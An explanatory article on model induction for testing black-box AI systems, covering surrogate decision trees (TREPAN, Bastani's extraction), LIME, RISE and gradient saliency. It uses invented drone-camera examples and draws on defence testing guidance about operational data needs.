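# Model induction as a way of testing black-box AI, and the operational data it needs

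## What is model induction, and why would a tester want it?

Model induction is a method for working out how an opaque computer system makes its decisions. A tester feeds the system many inputs, called *probes*, and records each answer. From these records the tester builds a simpler model, called the *induced model*, that gives roughly the same answers and that a person can follow. The system under study is a *black box*, meaning that the tester either cannot see how it gets from input to output or can see it but cannot interpret it. Large neural networks are usually black boxes of the second kind, because anyone with the file can read the millions of numbers inside, but a person can't tell from them how the network reaches its decisions.

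The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, used the term "model induction" in 2016 for one branch of its work on explainable AI. Military testers then adopted it. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report for the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) suggested model induction as one way to test black-box systems. They warned that the method takes large quantities of realistic inputs, which the people who train such systems already want for themselves.

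In this invented example, a camera system labels vehicles in drone footage, and 20% of its operational inputs are foggy. It errs on 40% of the foggy inputs and 2.5% of the clear ones. Out of 1,000 operational inputs, it makes 80 errors on the 200 foggy ones and 20 on the 800 clear ones, for an overall error rate of 10%. A tester who films only on clear days will measure 2.5% and see no sign that the system does worse in fog.

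### Too many situations to test

A system's *operational space* is the range of situations that its users expect it to meet. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. The guidebook's lists include ten weather factors, such as humidity, sun angle and visibility, and eight terrain factors, such as vegetation and snow. If each of these eighteen factors had only three settings, they would combine in 3¹⁸ ways, or about 387 million, without counting pedestrians, enemies or other vehicles. Two more factors with three settings each would bring the total to about 3.5 billion.

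So testers try some situations and reason from them to the rest. Porter and colleagues argue that "valid generalization is not possible without a model," using "model" loosely to mean an understanding of which conditions change the outcome. It can be a set of equations or an unwritten rule of thumb. The weaker the model, the closer an untested situation must be to a tested one for testers to generalize safely, and the more tests they need to cover the same range of situations.

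A random sample of 1,000 independent inputs from real operations would put the camera system's error rate at 10%, give or take about two percentage points, even if the tester had no idea what the system responds to. But that figure is an average over one mix of weather. It doesn't help a commander decide whether to rely on the system tomorrow in fog, and it stops being true when the unit moves to a foggier coast. An average cannot show where a system performs well and where it performs badly, which is what Porter and colleagues want testing to establish.

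### What an aircraft has and a classifier lacks

Aerospace engineers can rely on testing an aircraft at a modest number of points because they know the physics. They use aerodynamics to predict the flight envelope, the region of conditions in which the aircraft can fly safely. They then test near its edges and infer that the aircraft is safe between those points and will fail beyond them. Their measurements may be imprecise, but they are confident that the factors they vary govern how the aircraft flies. The same physics also applies to the next aircraft.

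A learned classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories after training on examples, and nobody has written down the cues it uses. The Department of Defense gives the example of an autonomous vehicle whose vision component appears to recognise stop signs but may trigger a stop at a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. Tests on ordinary streets would not necessarily expose the difference, because most things that shade of red on those streets are stop signs.

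Porter and colleagues give a more serious example. In many places the edge of a road coincides with a rise in the ground, such as a kerb or a bank. A car trained and tested in such places may learn to detect the rise instead of the edge, and still appear to detect the edge perfectly well. Such a car would drive off a cliff, because the road's edge has no rise there.

In these cases the tester lacks a *decision model*, an account of which information drives the system's decisions and how. For some systems, everyone already has one. A pressure-triggered landmine makes a decision of a sort, but people know that weight sets it off, so they can infer without testing that it will not distinguish a soldier from a farmer. A sentry robot that fires at approaching enemies has much the same task, but people don't know how it identifies an enemy. Until they find out, its test results support few conclusions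 about places where it wasn't tested.

A decision model also gives a tester more than a table of error rates by condition. Suppose the tester of the camera system has found the 40% error rate in fog. One possible cause (again invented) is that the system distinguishes trucks from cars by their shadows, which fog removes. If so, it should also fail under heavy cloud, which the test footage may not contain. If the cause is instead that fog blurs outlines, cloud should not matter. Both causes would explain the fog results equally well, so the tester can't predict from the error rate alone whether the system will fail under cloud.

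Porter and colleagues think that the "discontinuities" testers often worry about, points in the operational space where good behaviour abruptly turns bad, are usually places where the tester was wrong about the system's rule. The car at the cliff, for example, applied the same rule it had always applied. They would therefore have testers look for any behaviour that nobody predicted, including successes, since an unexpected success weakens the case for generalising as much as an unexpected failure does. Bad behaviour that testers can predict is easier to manage, because a commander can, for instance, keep the drone on the ground in fog.

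The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that a model can do well on tests by chance, because test cases are few compared with the possible inputs. It adds that stakeholders need assurance that the model decides "for the right reasons". In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) drew lessons from their work in DARPA's programme, some of it on agents that learn by trial and reward. Many agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle. Intuition is not a safe substitute for a decision model either, since human subjects formed wildly wrong pictures of how the AI systems worked and were slow to give them up.

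### DARPA's definition

DARPA's explainable AI programme began in May 2017. Its call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), defined model induction as techniques that would experiment with any machine-learning model, treated as a black box, "to infer an approximate, explainable model". Because the techniques are meant for any model, they do not depend on how the system's makers built it. Their evidence is the system's outputs for the inputs it is given. The induced model is only approximate, so it will sometimes disagree with the system.

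The call named two other strategies. *Deep explanation* changes deep learning itself, so that a network learns features people can recognise, or adds a second network that generates explanations, much as existing networks write captions for pictures. *Interpretable models* replace the opaque network with a model whose structure people can read, such as a short list of if-then rules or a diagram of causes and effects. *Improving Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process* (2019) points out that both are design choices made before training, whereas model induction comes after it.

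A developer can choose a more readable design, but a tester who receives a finished network cannot, and may not even receive the code. Porter and colleagues had met programmes that refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions, so a system could be a black box to testers even when its developer understood it. Some of these programmes also barred testers from attaching recording instruments, which prevented them from using data-driven methods too. Model induction needs less access than reading the design does, but testers still need permission to send inputs and observe the outputs.

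DARPA had another reason for wanting several strategies. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe an apparent tension between performance and explainability, in which the methods that predict best, such as deep learning, are often the hardest to explain. They call their graph of this tension notional, so it is better read as a working assumption than as a measurement. Model induction avoids this trade-off because the original system stays in service unchanged. However, the readable model is separate from that system and can describe it incorrectly.

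DARPA's purposes are similar to a tester's but not identical. The programme served end users, such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to act on a recommendation. Gunning's (2016) briefing to prospective bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, included "When do you fail?" in its list of users' questions, which is a tester's question too. But in its call, DARPA also welcomed techniques that would "rationalize" a system's behaviour by composing plausible explanations for it. Such an explanation may be of some use to an analyst, but it is of very little use to a tester unless it also predicts what the system will do next.

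*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives "model distillation" and "student-teacher approach" as other names for model induction, and "surrogate" or "proxy" for the induced model. Porter and colleagues use the term more broadly than DARPA did, including maps of which parts of an image most influenced an answer and methods that trace a network's intermediate layers, some of which require access to the network's internals. LIME, the system that DARPA cited in 2016 as its example of model induction, has since appeared among the diagnostic tools in the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems.

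### Three things that people call labels

Much of the confusion about how much data model induction needs comes from the word "label", which can mean any of three things. For example, a frame from the drone might show a truck in fog, which the camera system classifies as a car.

| | In this frame | Where it comes from | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's output | car | the system itself | fitting the induced model |
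| Task label | truck | a person, or a reliable record of what was there | measuring how often the system is right |
| Factor label | fog | a person, or a source such as a weather log | stating the induced model in human terms |

To fit an induced model, a tester needs the outputs and can do without the task labels. Write *f*(*x*) for the system's output on a probe *x*, and *g*(*x*) for the answer that the induced model gives on the same probe. With *n* probes, the tester searches some family of simple models for the *g* that makes the rate of disagreement as small as possible:

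disagreement = (number of probes on which *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)) ÷ *n*

The formula does not include the correct answer, *y*(*x*). *Programs as Black-Box Explanations* (2016), for example, altered an input many times, collected the classifier's predictions on the altered copies, and fitted a short program to those predictions. The drone's tester could likewise run 10,000 unlabelled frames through the camera system and fit an induced model to the results without anyone checking which vehicles the frames really showed.

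To get a rule such as "in fog, the system calls most trucks cars", a tester needs factor labels, in this case a record made by a person or a machine of which frames are foggy. A model that works directly on pixels does not need these labels, but few people could understand it.

The same distinction separates two scores that are easy to confuse. *Fidelity* is how often the induced model gives the same output as the system, *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*). *Accuracy* is how often the system gives the correct output, *f*(*x*) = *y*(*x*). An induced model that copied the camera system perfectly would have a fidelity of 100% and reproduce all 100 errors in every 1,000 inputs, while the system's accuracy would still be 90%. An induced model that always named the vehicle correctly would have a fidelity of 90%, because it would agree with the system on the 900 inputs the system gets right, but it would predict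 none of the errors the tester wants to find.

### The IDA argument

According to Porter and colleagues, testers without a decision model must either test everything or accept an unknown amount of risk. They call the first option functionally impossible and expect the second to lead to the deaths of service members. They propose that testers obtain a decision model and then verify, validate and accredit it.

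How testers obtain a model of a system depends on the system's design. If it works through explicit rules, or passes meaningful information between separate parts, they can learn a good deal by reading the design. If it is a single large neural network, reading the design doesn't help, and they have to use model induction to learn from data. In mixed designs they can do some of each. When testers know what kind of information goes into a component, they can feed it made-up values from across the whole range, which makes the data much easier to supply. Data is therefore hardest to supply for large networks that testers can't separate into components.

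An expert then quickly reviews the decision model, because sometimes the model alone is enough to reject the system. For example, if a car finds the edge of the road by its painted lines, the expert can see that the car will fail on gravel. A system meant for gravel roads should then go back to its designers before anyone spends more on tests.

After a decision model passes the review, testers still have to check whether they can trust it. To verify it, they derive predictions from it and check whether it adequately explains what the system does. To validate it, they check whether the predictions hold in realistic conditions, first in simulation and then in live trials. Accreditation, in ordinary defence usage, is the formal decision to accept a model for a stated purpose. Porter and colleagues expect testers to repeat this process several times, trying to prove the model wrong and revising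 it when they succeed. The model can be incomplete as long as it is good enough to make predictions.

Model induction also poses a data problem. Porter and colleagues write that its techniques all rest on the assumption that testers have large quantities of valid, operationally relevant inputs, but they don't give a figure for "large". A *valid input* is one that could occur in use and reaches the system in the form its sensors or users would supply. An *operationally relevant input* is a valid one drawn from the situations, and in the proportions, that matter for the intended job.

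The road-edge case shows why the relevance of the probes matters as well as their number. If every probe comes from a street with kerbs, an induced model based on the rise in the ground will match the car's behaviour as often as one based on the end of the tarmac. Probing a million more such streets would not distinguish the two models, but probing a few roads with flat verges might.

Porter and colleagues also discuss competition for these inputs. Developers of learned systems already have to divide their data between training and testing, and model induction adds to the demand for test data. Testers need some *held-out data*, which no one uses to train the system or to make any choice while building it or the induced model, because a score on familiar examples overstates the system's performance. The supply is also limited. Five years after Porter and colleagues' paper, the Department of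 Defense still described large, operationally representative samples as difficult to obtain, especially for combat against foreign adversaries.

The obvious way to save data would be to probe the system with the data that trained it. The report states as facts that model induction needs inputs and puts added strain on data, and it cites published work on the danger of failing to keep data back. But its two most practical claims about data are speculative. It calls the extent to which model induction can reuse training data "a matter of speculation currently", and it speculates that any reuse would at least require huge efforts to relabel the data.

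Porter and colleagues also don't say which labels they mean. Factor labels seem more likely than task labels, which an ordinary classifier's training data already include and which aren't used to fit an induced model. Just before this passage, they describe researchers who label smaller features in images to link those features to parts of a network, and they note that this work is extremely labour-intensive and has had mixed success. If this is the relabelling they feared, its purpose is to make the induced model readable, and the amount of work depends on how many of the relevant conditions were recorded when the data were collected. For the drone, storing a visibility reading with each frame might avoid most of the work of marking fog by hand.

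## How do the techniques build a model from a system's answers?

Methods of model induction differ in where the probes come from and in how much of the system's behaviour the induced model has to copy. A *global* model covers every input the system might get, while a *local* one covers only inputs close to a given one. A local model can be far simpler, but the tester needs a new one for each input of interest. For images, other methods map the regions that mattered to one answer. All of these methods suit a system that takes one input and returns one answer, as the drone's camera system does. Systems that act in sequence are harder to model, because each action changes the next input.

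### Growing a decision tree

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. An input starts at the top, or root, follows the branch for each answer, and ends at a leaf, which holds the tree's output. Suppose the drone's tester runs 100 operational frames through the camera system and notes three factors for each frame: fog, a visible shadow, and a vehicle body longer than six metres. The (invented) results are as follows.

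| Fog | Shadow | Long body | Frames | System's output is "truck" | System's output is "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | yes | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 40 | 1 | 39 |
| yes | no | yes | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| yes | no | no | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A tree-growing program starts with a single leaf that holds the commonest output, "car", which matches the system on 58 of the 100 frames. The program then tries every available question and keeps the one that best separates the two outputs. A question about body length raises the number of matches to 90, since the system answers "truck" for 41 of the 50 long vehicles and "car" for 49 of the 50 short ones. A question about fog would leave it at 58. The program then searches again inside each branch. Among the long vehicles, a question about shadow brings the total to 96, and the program stops with this tree:

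- short body: "car"
- long body with a shadow: "truck"
- long body without a shadow: "car"

The tree's fidelity is 96%, but only on the frames the program used to grow it, so the tester would need new frames for a fair figure. If the long vehicles are all trucks and the short ones all cars, the system made ten errors. A tree that stopped after body length would classify every vehicle correctly and so predict none of those errors. The tree that includes the question about shadow predicts eight of them, all trucks in fog.

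The question about shadow may still be the wrong one. Every foggy frame in the sample lacks a shadow and every clear frame has one, so a question about fog would give the same 96%, and the program has to choose between the two arbitrarily. It would need frames shot under heavy cloud to tell them apart, and this sample has none.

### Letting the program ask for more examples

Tree-growing programs that work from a fixed set of examples also run short of them. If a program splits 400 examples evenly four times, each group holds 25, so the questions near the bottom of the tree rest on very little. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, got round this with a program called TREPAN. They pointed out that someone copying a trained network has an advantage over someone learning from data alone, because the network will label any input at all.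 TREPAN therefore makes up new examples wherever the real ones run out. It works like this:

1. TREPAN runs the network's training examples through the network and records the outputs in place of the correct answers.
2. It picks the leaf where another question could improve the copy most. The score for each leaf is reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of all inputs that end up there and fidelity is the tree's rate of agreement with the network on those inputs.
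3. It tops up the examples at that leaf to at least 1,000. For each made-up example it draws a value for every feature (a column of the data, such as age) at random, following how often each value occurs in the training data. The values must fit the answers on the path down to the leaf. The network then labels the example.
4. It chooses the question that best separates the network's outputs. A question may take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which can replace several ordinary questions.
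5. It closes a leaf once it is confident that nearly all inputs there get the same output, and it stops altogether at a size limit, which was 15 questions in the published experiments.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets. Its fidelity on test examples ranged from 85.7% for recognising promoters in DNA to 95.9% for predicting politicians' party from their votes in Congress. They also grew trees directly from the data with C4.5, a standard program. On heart disease, the C4.5 trees were right 71.0% of the time, compared with 81.8% for TREPAN's trees and 84.5% for the networks themselves. For finding protein-coding regions in DNA, the C4.5 trees used 155 questions on average, compared with ten for TREPAN's. The networks were small by later standards, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, and their inputs were tables with 13 to 64 features.

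TREPAN draws each feature independently of the others. In the camera example, fog occurs in 20% of the frames and shadow in 80%, so independent draws would make 16% of the new examples clear without a shadow. Those are the cloudy frames that the tester was missing. Another 16% would be foggy with a crisp shadow, a combination that hardly ever occurs. A camera system also takes pixels as input, not values like "fog: no, shadow: no", so somebody would have to film or render each of these frames. TREPAN's method works directly only when the system's own inputs are readable columns.

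### Bastani's tree extraction

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) also queries the black box for more labels, but generates the inputs differently. Its program first fits a *mixture of Gaussians* to the training data, which describes the data as several overlapping clouds of points. Features vary independently within each cloud, but the clouds sit in different places. One cloud could hold foggy frames without shadows and another clear frames with shadows, so the generated inputs keep some of the combinations found in real data.

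To grow the tree, the program draws a fixed number of new inputs at each leaf, all of which satisfy the answers on the path to that leaf, and gets the black box's outputs for them. It then picks the question with the greatest gain:

gain = H(leaf) − H(yes branch) − H(no branch)

*H* is the chance that the black box gives different outputs for two random inputs from the group, multiplied by the group's share of all inputs. In the camera table, *H* is 0.49 at the root. Asking about body length lowers the total for the two branches to 0.17, while asking about fog lowers it only to 0.44.

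An older method, born-again trees, also generates inputs, but it draws them from the whole space and discards those that don't reach the leaf. If one input in a thousand reaches a leaf, that method needs about a million draws to get a thousand usable inputs. Bastani and colleagues draw directly from the part of each cloud that satisfies the conditions on the path to the leaf, so every input they draw is usable.

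Their main test concerned the risk of type II diabetes. They had records for 578 patients of one healthcare provider, with 384 features covering diagnoses, medications and demographics. They trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined, on 404 of the patients and kept 174 for testing. Then they extracted trees using 1,000 new inputs at a time. Only 11.8% of the patients had diabetes, so a copy that always predicted "low risk" could agree with the forest most of the time and still be useless. They therefore scored fidelity with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when the copy finds more of the forest's high-risk patients and wrongly adds fewer others.

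Their trees had higher fidelity than born-again trees and trees from CART, another standard program, at every size they tried. These comparisons used the median over 20 random divisions of the patients. A 31-node tree also clearly beat a rule list, which is a chain of if-then-else statements. A method that produces unordered sets of rules could not handle that many features. The forest predicted the patients' true outcomes poorly, with an F1 of only 0.24, but that doesn't count against the trees, which were meant to copy the forest.

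On other datasets the margin over CART was often slight. For a forest trained on breast-cancer data, the F1 score was 0.957, against 0.945 for CART. The margin was wider for a forest trained on data from only 97 prostate-cancer patients (0.900 against 0.818), which fits the idea that invented inputs help most where real ones are scarce. But it was narrower for a neural network trained on the same patients (0.842 against 0.820).

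Bastani and colleagues also proved that, with enough samples, the extracted tree converges to the tree that unlimited samples would produce. The proof doesn't show that this ideal tree agrees with the black box, since a small tree may be too simple to copy it. It also assumes that no two questions tie for best. Bastani and colleagues consider a tie very unlikely in practice, but conditions that nearly always occur together, like fog and missing shadows, can easily produce a near-tie. When they extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest with 2,000 samples at a time, pairs of trees shared 52% of their corresponding nodes on average. With 20,000 samples the figure was 67%, while born-again trees reached only 25%. Two testers using the same method on the same system could therefore extract noticeably different rules.

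Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the diabetes tree labelled people as low risk if they had any of several other diagnoses, including a fungal infection of the nail. A physician told the researchers that these conditions have no known connection with diabetes. The pattern probably arose because such patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have dealt with their diabetes risk at the same time. The forest had the same pattern, and acting on it would mean withdrawing preventive care from people who needed it. A ranking of features by overall importance would not have revealed it, because these diagnoses mattered only within that one group of patients and none was in the forest's top 40.

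In a shorter paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), the same researchers, Bastani, Kim and Bastani, tested whether extracted trees would reveal a known fault. They trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included the time until it returned as an input. That input appeared in all ten extracted trees, and at the root of six. Extracted trees can omit subtler influences, though. In forests that predicted students' grades, gender appeared in seven of ten trees. In those seven cases, changing the recorded gender moved the forest's prediction by 0.31 to 0.70 points out of 20. In the three cases where the tree left gender out, the same change still moved the prediction by 0.11 to 0.32 points. So a tester can't conclude that a system ignores a factor just because a small tree doesn't include it.

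### Sweeping the inputs, and better trees

When a system has very few inputs, the tester can try nearly every combination instead of drawing at random. Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Why did you do that?*, trained a small network to stop or go at a traffic light, given the colour and the distance. For each colour, they tested distances from 0 to 100 metres in one-metre steps and kept the points where the output changed, along with both ends of the range. A second program then searched for a short rule consistent with those points. For the red light, it found the rule they had trained the network to follow, to stop if the light is less than 60 metres away.

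The sweep also revealed small differences between the intended rule and the learned one. The network was trained to stop at amber between 10 and 80 metres, but it stopped between 9 and 78. Even with only four inputs, the rule-finding program was too slow to handle all three colours together, so Paçacı and colleagues gave it only the points for red. Their plain-English version of the red-light rule swaps "stop" and "go", which is a good reason to test the final wording of any induced rule against the system.

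More recent work has mainly improved the fitting. TREPAN, CART and Bastani's program all choose one question at a time and never revise it, so an early choice can spoil the rest of the tree. Finding the best possible tree is computationally very hard, but *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) lists exact algorithms that faster computers have made practical. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), testers could use such solvers directly on a black box by replacing the correct answers with the black box's outputs. They could also impose conditions, such as a maximum depth. An exact solver finds the best tree only for the probes it receives, so it would not make up for the missing cloudy frames.

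Simple greedy trees are also still used. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool that lets people query a tree about a black box's decisions. To set it up, the user runs a table of data through the black box and grows a small tree on the predicted labels.

### Explaining one answer at a time

A tree that copies a complicated image classifier across all inputs may have to be either enormous or inaccurate. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed copying the system's behaviour only for inputs close to a chosen one. This method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), was DARPA's example of model induction.

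LIME starts from a single frame, *x*. It cuts the frame into patches of similar pixels, known as super-pixels, and makes many altered copies by greying out random selections of patches. The system processes each copy, and LIME records its confidence in one class, such as "truck". No further real frames are necessary, since every probe is a damaged version of the original. For text, LIME removes words instead of patches. It then looks for the explanation ξ(*x*) that solves

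ξ(*x*) = the *g* in *G* that minimises L(*f*, *g*, π_x) + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the system and *G* is the family of simple models on offer. Ribeiro and colleagues mostly used linear models, which add up a weight for each patch that is still visible. The term π_x gives each altered copy *z* a weight according to how close it is to the original:

π_x(*z*) = exp(−D(*x*, *z*)² ÷ σ²)

D is a distance, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away gets only 0.02. L is the copying error, with nearby copies counting most:

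L = sum over all copies of π_x(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

The symbol *z*′ lists the patches visible in *z* and is the only input to *g*. The term Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues limit how many patches or words the explanation may use, often to ten. Without Ω, the method could lower L by using hundreds of patches, making the explanation too long to read.

Take a sunny frame of a truck with three patches: the body, the shadow and the road. Suppose the system's confidence in "truck" is 0.90 for the whole frame, 0.70 with the body greyed out, 0.30 with the shadow greyed out, and 0.10 with both greyed out. Greying the road changes nothing. The linear model

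*g* = 0.10 + 0.20 × body + 0.60 × shadow

where each patch counts as 1 if visible and 0 if not, matches all of these figures, so L is zero. It tells the tester that on this frame the system relies on the shadow three times as much as on the vehicle.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people notice a bad rule. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to call any animal on a snowy background a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue and ten trusted the classifier. After seeing LIME's explanations, 25 mentioned snow and three trusted it. The rule was crude and the students were trained, so the experiment doesn't show that LIME would expose a subtler fault.

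In another example from the LIME paper, a classifier that separated online messages about atheism from those about Christianity was 94% accurate on held-out messages but only 57.3% accurate on web pages from outside the original collection. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with religion. A second version, trained without many of the misleading words, was less accurate on the held-out messages (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the worse classifier.

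LIME can only describe a system in terms of the pieces it removes, so it misses some rules. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that calls sepia photographs "retro". No single patch makes a photograph sepia, so greying out patches will not reveal the rule. Similarly, if haze over the whole frame causes the camera system's mistakes, LIME may highlight the truck's cab or wheels and never identify fog as the cause. Greyed-out frames are also unlike anything the drone will film, and the system may respond to them in ways it never would in use.

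By January 2025, more than 21,000 papers had cited LIME. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to improve it and groups its problems into five types. Altered copies of the input may miss the part of the neighbourhood where the system changes its answer (locality), the simple model may copy the system badly (fidelity), and users may not understand the result (interpretability). Repeated runs may give different explanations (stability), and each explanation takes time to produce (efficiency). Fixing one problem can worsen another, since extra probes make the results more stable but slower to produce.

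Several newer methods replace the linear model. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compared three local models on five datasets as the black box was made increasingly complex. Linear models lost fidelity most steeply. Ordinary trees also lost fidelity, because their hard yes-or-no splits fit curved boundaries badly, but trees with gradual splits lost much less. A black box may therefore not be simple even close to a single input, and a tester who uses the original linear LIME on a modern network should check the fit each time. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) checks the fit by drawing 50,000 artificial points around the input and measuring how far the local model's predicted probabilities differ from the black box's. This can show that the local model copies the system well on artificial points, but the tester still has to check it on real inputs.

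### Masking parts of an image

LIME's results depend on how it divides the image into patches. If one patch covered parts of both the truck and its shadow, it would be unclear which of them mattered. *RISE* (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation; Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) avoids fixed patches by hiding random parts of the image, and it gives every pixel a score. DARPA's explainable AI programme helped fund the work.

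RISE begins with a coarse grid of 7 × 7 cells and switches each cell on or off at random, with equal chances. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image, softens the edges and shifts it by a random amount. Multiplying the image by this mask darkens the cells that are off. The system then returns its confidence in the chosen class, and RISE repeats the process with thousands of masks. The importance of a pixel λ is

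S(λ) ≈ [1 ÷ (*N* × E[M])] × sum over masks of *f*(*I* ⊙ M_i) × M_i(λ)

*N* is the number of masks, *I* ⊙ M_i is the image under mask *i*, M_i(λ) is how visible the pixel is under that mask, and E[M] is its average visibility, about one half. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that, apart from the softened edges, the score is the system's average confidence over the masks in which that pixel is visible.

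If RISE masked the same three regions in the truck frame in all eight possible ways, its scores would compare with LIME's weights as follows.

| Region | Weight in LIME's linear model | RISE score |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Body | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Road | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Both methods rank the shadow first. The road has no effect, but it gets a RISE score of 0.50 because that is the average confidence over all the masks. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and a map that shows the road in a warm colour could easily mislead someone who didn't know that.

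The coarse grid limits the number of possible masks, but 49 cells still allow about 560 trillion. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. With too few masks, the resulting maps are mostly noise. *GeoXplain* (2026), which applied RISE to weather-forecasting models, found that maps from separate runs had a correlation of only about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) treats the amount of computation RISE needs as its main practical drawback. It proposes a black-box method that needs less computation and uses Sobol indices, a standard measure of how much each input contributes to the variation in an output.

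One of the published maps shows why a network reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. The evidence for "cow" came from a black sheep, while the network recognised the white ones correctly. To compare methods more systematically, Petsiuk and colleagues deleted pixels in order of importance and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. A good map should make it fall quickly, so a smaller area under the confidence curve is better. For the network ResNet50, the area was 0.108 with RISE and 0.122 with LIME. The comparison somewhat favours RISE, which used 8,000 probes per image while LIME used 1,000.

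The original method needs a classifier that gives a confidence score for the whole image. According to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), a later version called D-RISE handles systems that also locate objects by scoring how well each detection in a masked image matches the original in class and position. A drone that has to find vehicles before it classifies them would need this version.

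### Why gradient maps are different

Gradient saliency produces similar-looking pictures from a different kind of evidence. In its simplest form, the score of a pixel is

M(*x*) = |∂F_c(*x*) ÷ ∂*x*|

A pixel's gradient is how strongly the network's score for class *c* would respond to a tiny change in that pixel. To calculate it, a program works backwards through the network's layers, so it needs the weights. Grad-CAM, a popular related method, also needs the values inside one of the layers. RISE and LIME need only inputs and outputs, so testers can use them even if their contractor refuses to hand over the network, provided that the system reports its confidence and accepts altered images.

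Access to the internals doesn't always produce a better map. In the deletion test on ResNet50, Grad-CAM's area was 0.123, slightly worse than both RISE and LIME. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a baseline because a method that reads the internals gains nothing from them if its map is no more faithful than RISE's.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 mapping methods on eight image networks in *Does Explainability Transfer?* Most earlier evidence came from convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbourhoods. Many newer systems are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The rankings of methods on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. Two methods that read a transformer's internal attention values worked on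 only one of the seven transformer designs, whereas RISE, LIME and simple occlusion could run on all eight networks. A method that runs on a network may still be unreliable, and a common measure of faithfulness barely distinguished good methods from bad. Good scores on older networks therefore give a tester little reason to expect a mapping method to perform as well on a new one.

### From these models to the whole operational space

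Of these methods, only a global model gives a prediction for every situation the drone might meet. But its fidelity is an average over whatever inputs the tester used, and common situations dominate the average. TREPAN, for example, scores each leaf by multiplying the share of all inputs that reach it by the share of those inputs on which the tree disagrees with the system. A leaf that 1% of inputs reach, with 40% disagreement, scores 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004. A leaf that half of all inputs reach, with 2% disagreement, scores 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01, so TREPAN expands the second leaf first. If the size limit then stops the tree, the rare leaf keeps its inaccurate rule, even if it covers the only conditions in which the drone might fire on a school bus. A tester can counter this by giving dangerous conditions more weight than their frequency alone would give them, and by reporting fidelity separately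 for each leaf.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global model can smooth away differences in the system's behavior between conditions. One remedy it describes is to combine several local models and give each the most weight in its own region. A tester also cannot prove that a decision tree matches a black box on every input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that a computer can quickly establish whether two decision trees are equivalent by inspecting their leaves. A black box has no leaves to inspect, so the tester knows only how well the tree agrees with it on the probes tried.

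LIME explains single cases, so a tester has to build up the wider picture from them. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a program called SP-LIME to choose which cases to look at. It explains every input in a collection and scores each feature's importance, which grows with the feature's weights across all the explanations. It then selects a small set of inputs one at a time, aiming to cover as much of that importance as possible with their explanations. This method is certain to reach at least 63% of the best achievable coverage. In their experiment with the religious messages, people who saw inputs chosen by SP-LIME were much better at identifying the sounder classifier than people who saw randomly chosen inputs.

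This works for text because the same word can appear in many messages. Image patches can't be matched by position in the same way, because the fourteenth patch of one frame is unrelated to the fourteenth patch of the next. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested matching patches by colour or other properties but left that for future work. SP-LIME also selects only from the collection it is given, so if the drone never filmed in snow, the selected frames can't show how it behaves there. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting how the tester defined each neighbourhood, what share of test cases had an acceptable local fit, and where local and global models disagree. Those disagreements are good places to probe next.

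A RISE map covers the least. It concerns one answer about one image and doesn't predict the system's output for the next frame, so it is an induced model only in Porter and colleagues' loose sense of the term. But it can help a tester decide what to measure. The tester of the camera system might never have thought of recording shadows. If map after map highlights the ground beside the truck, the tester can add a column for shadow to the table, collect some frames under heavy cloud, and grow the tree again.

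## How is a system that acts over time probed?

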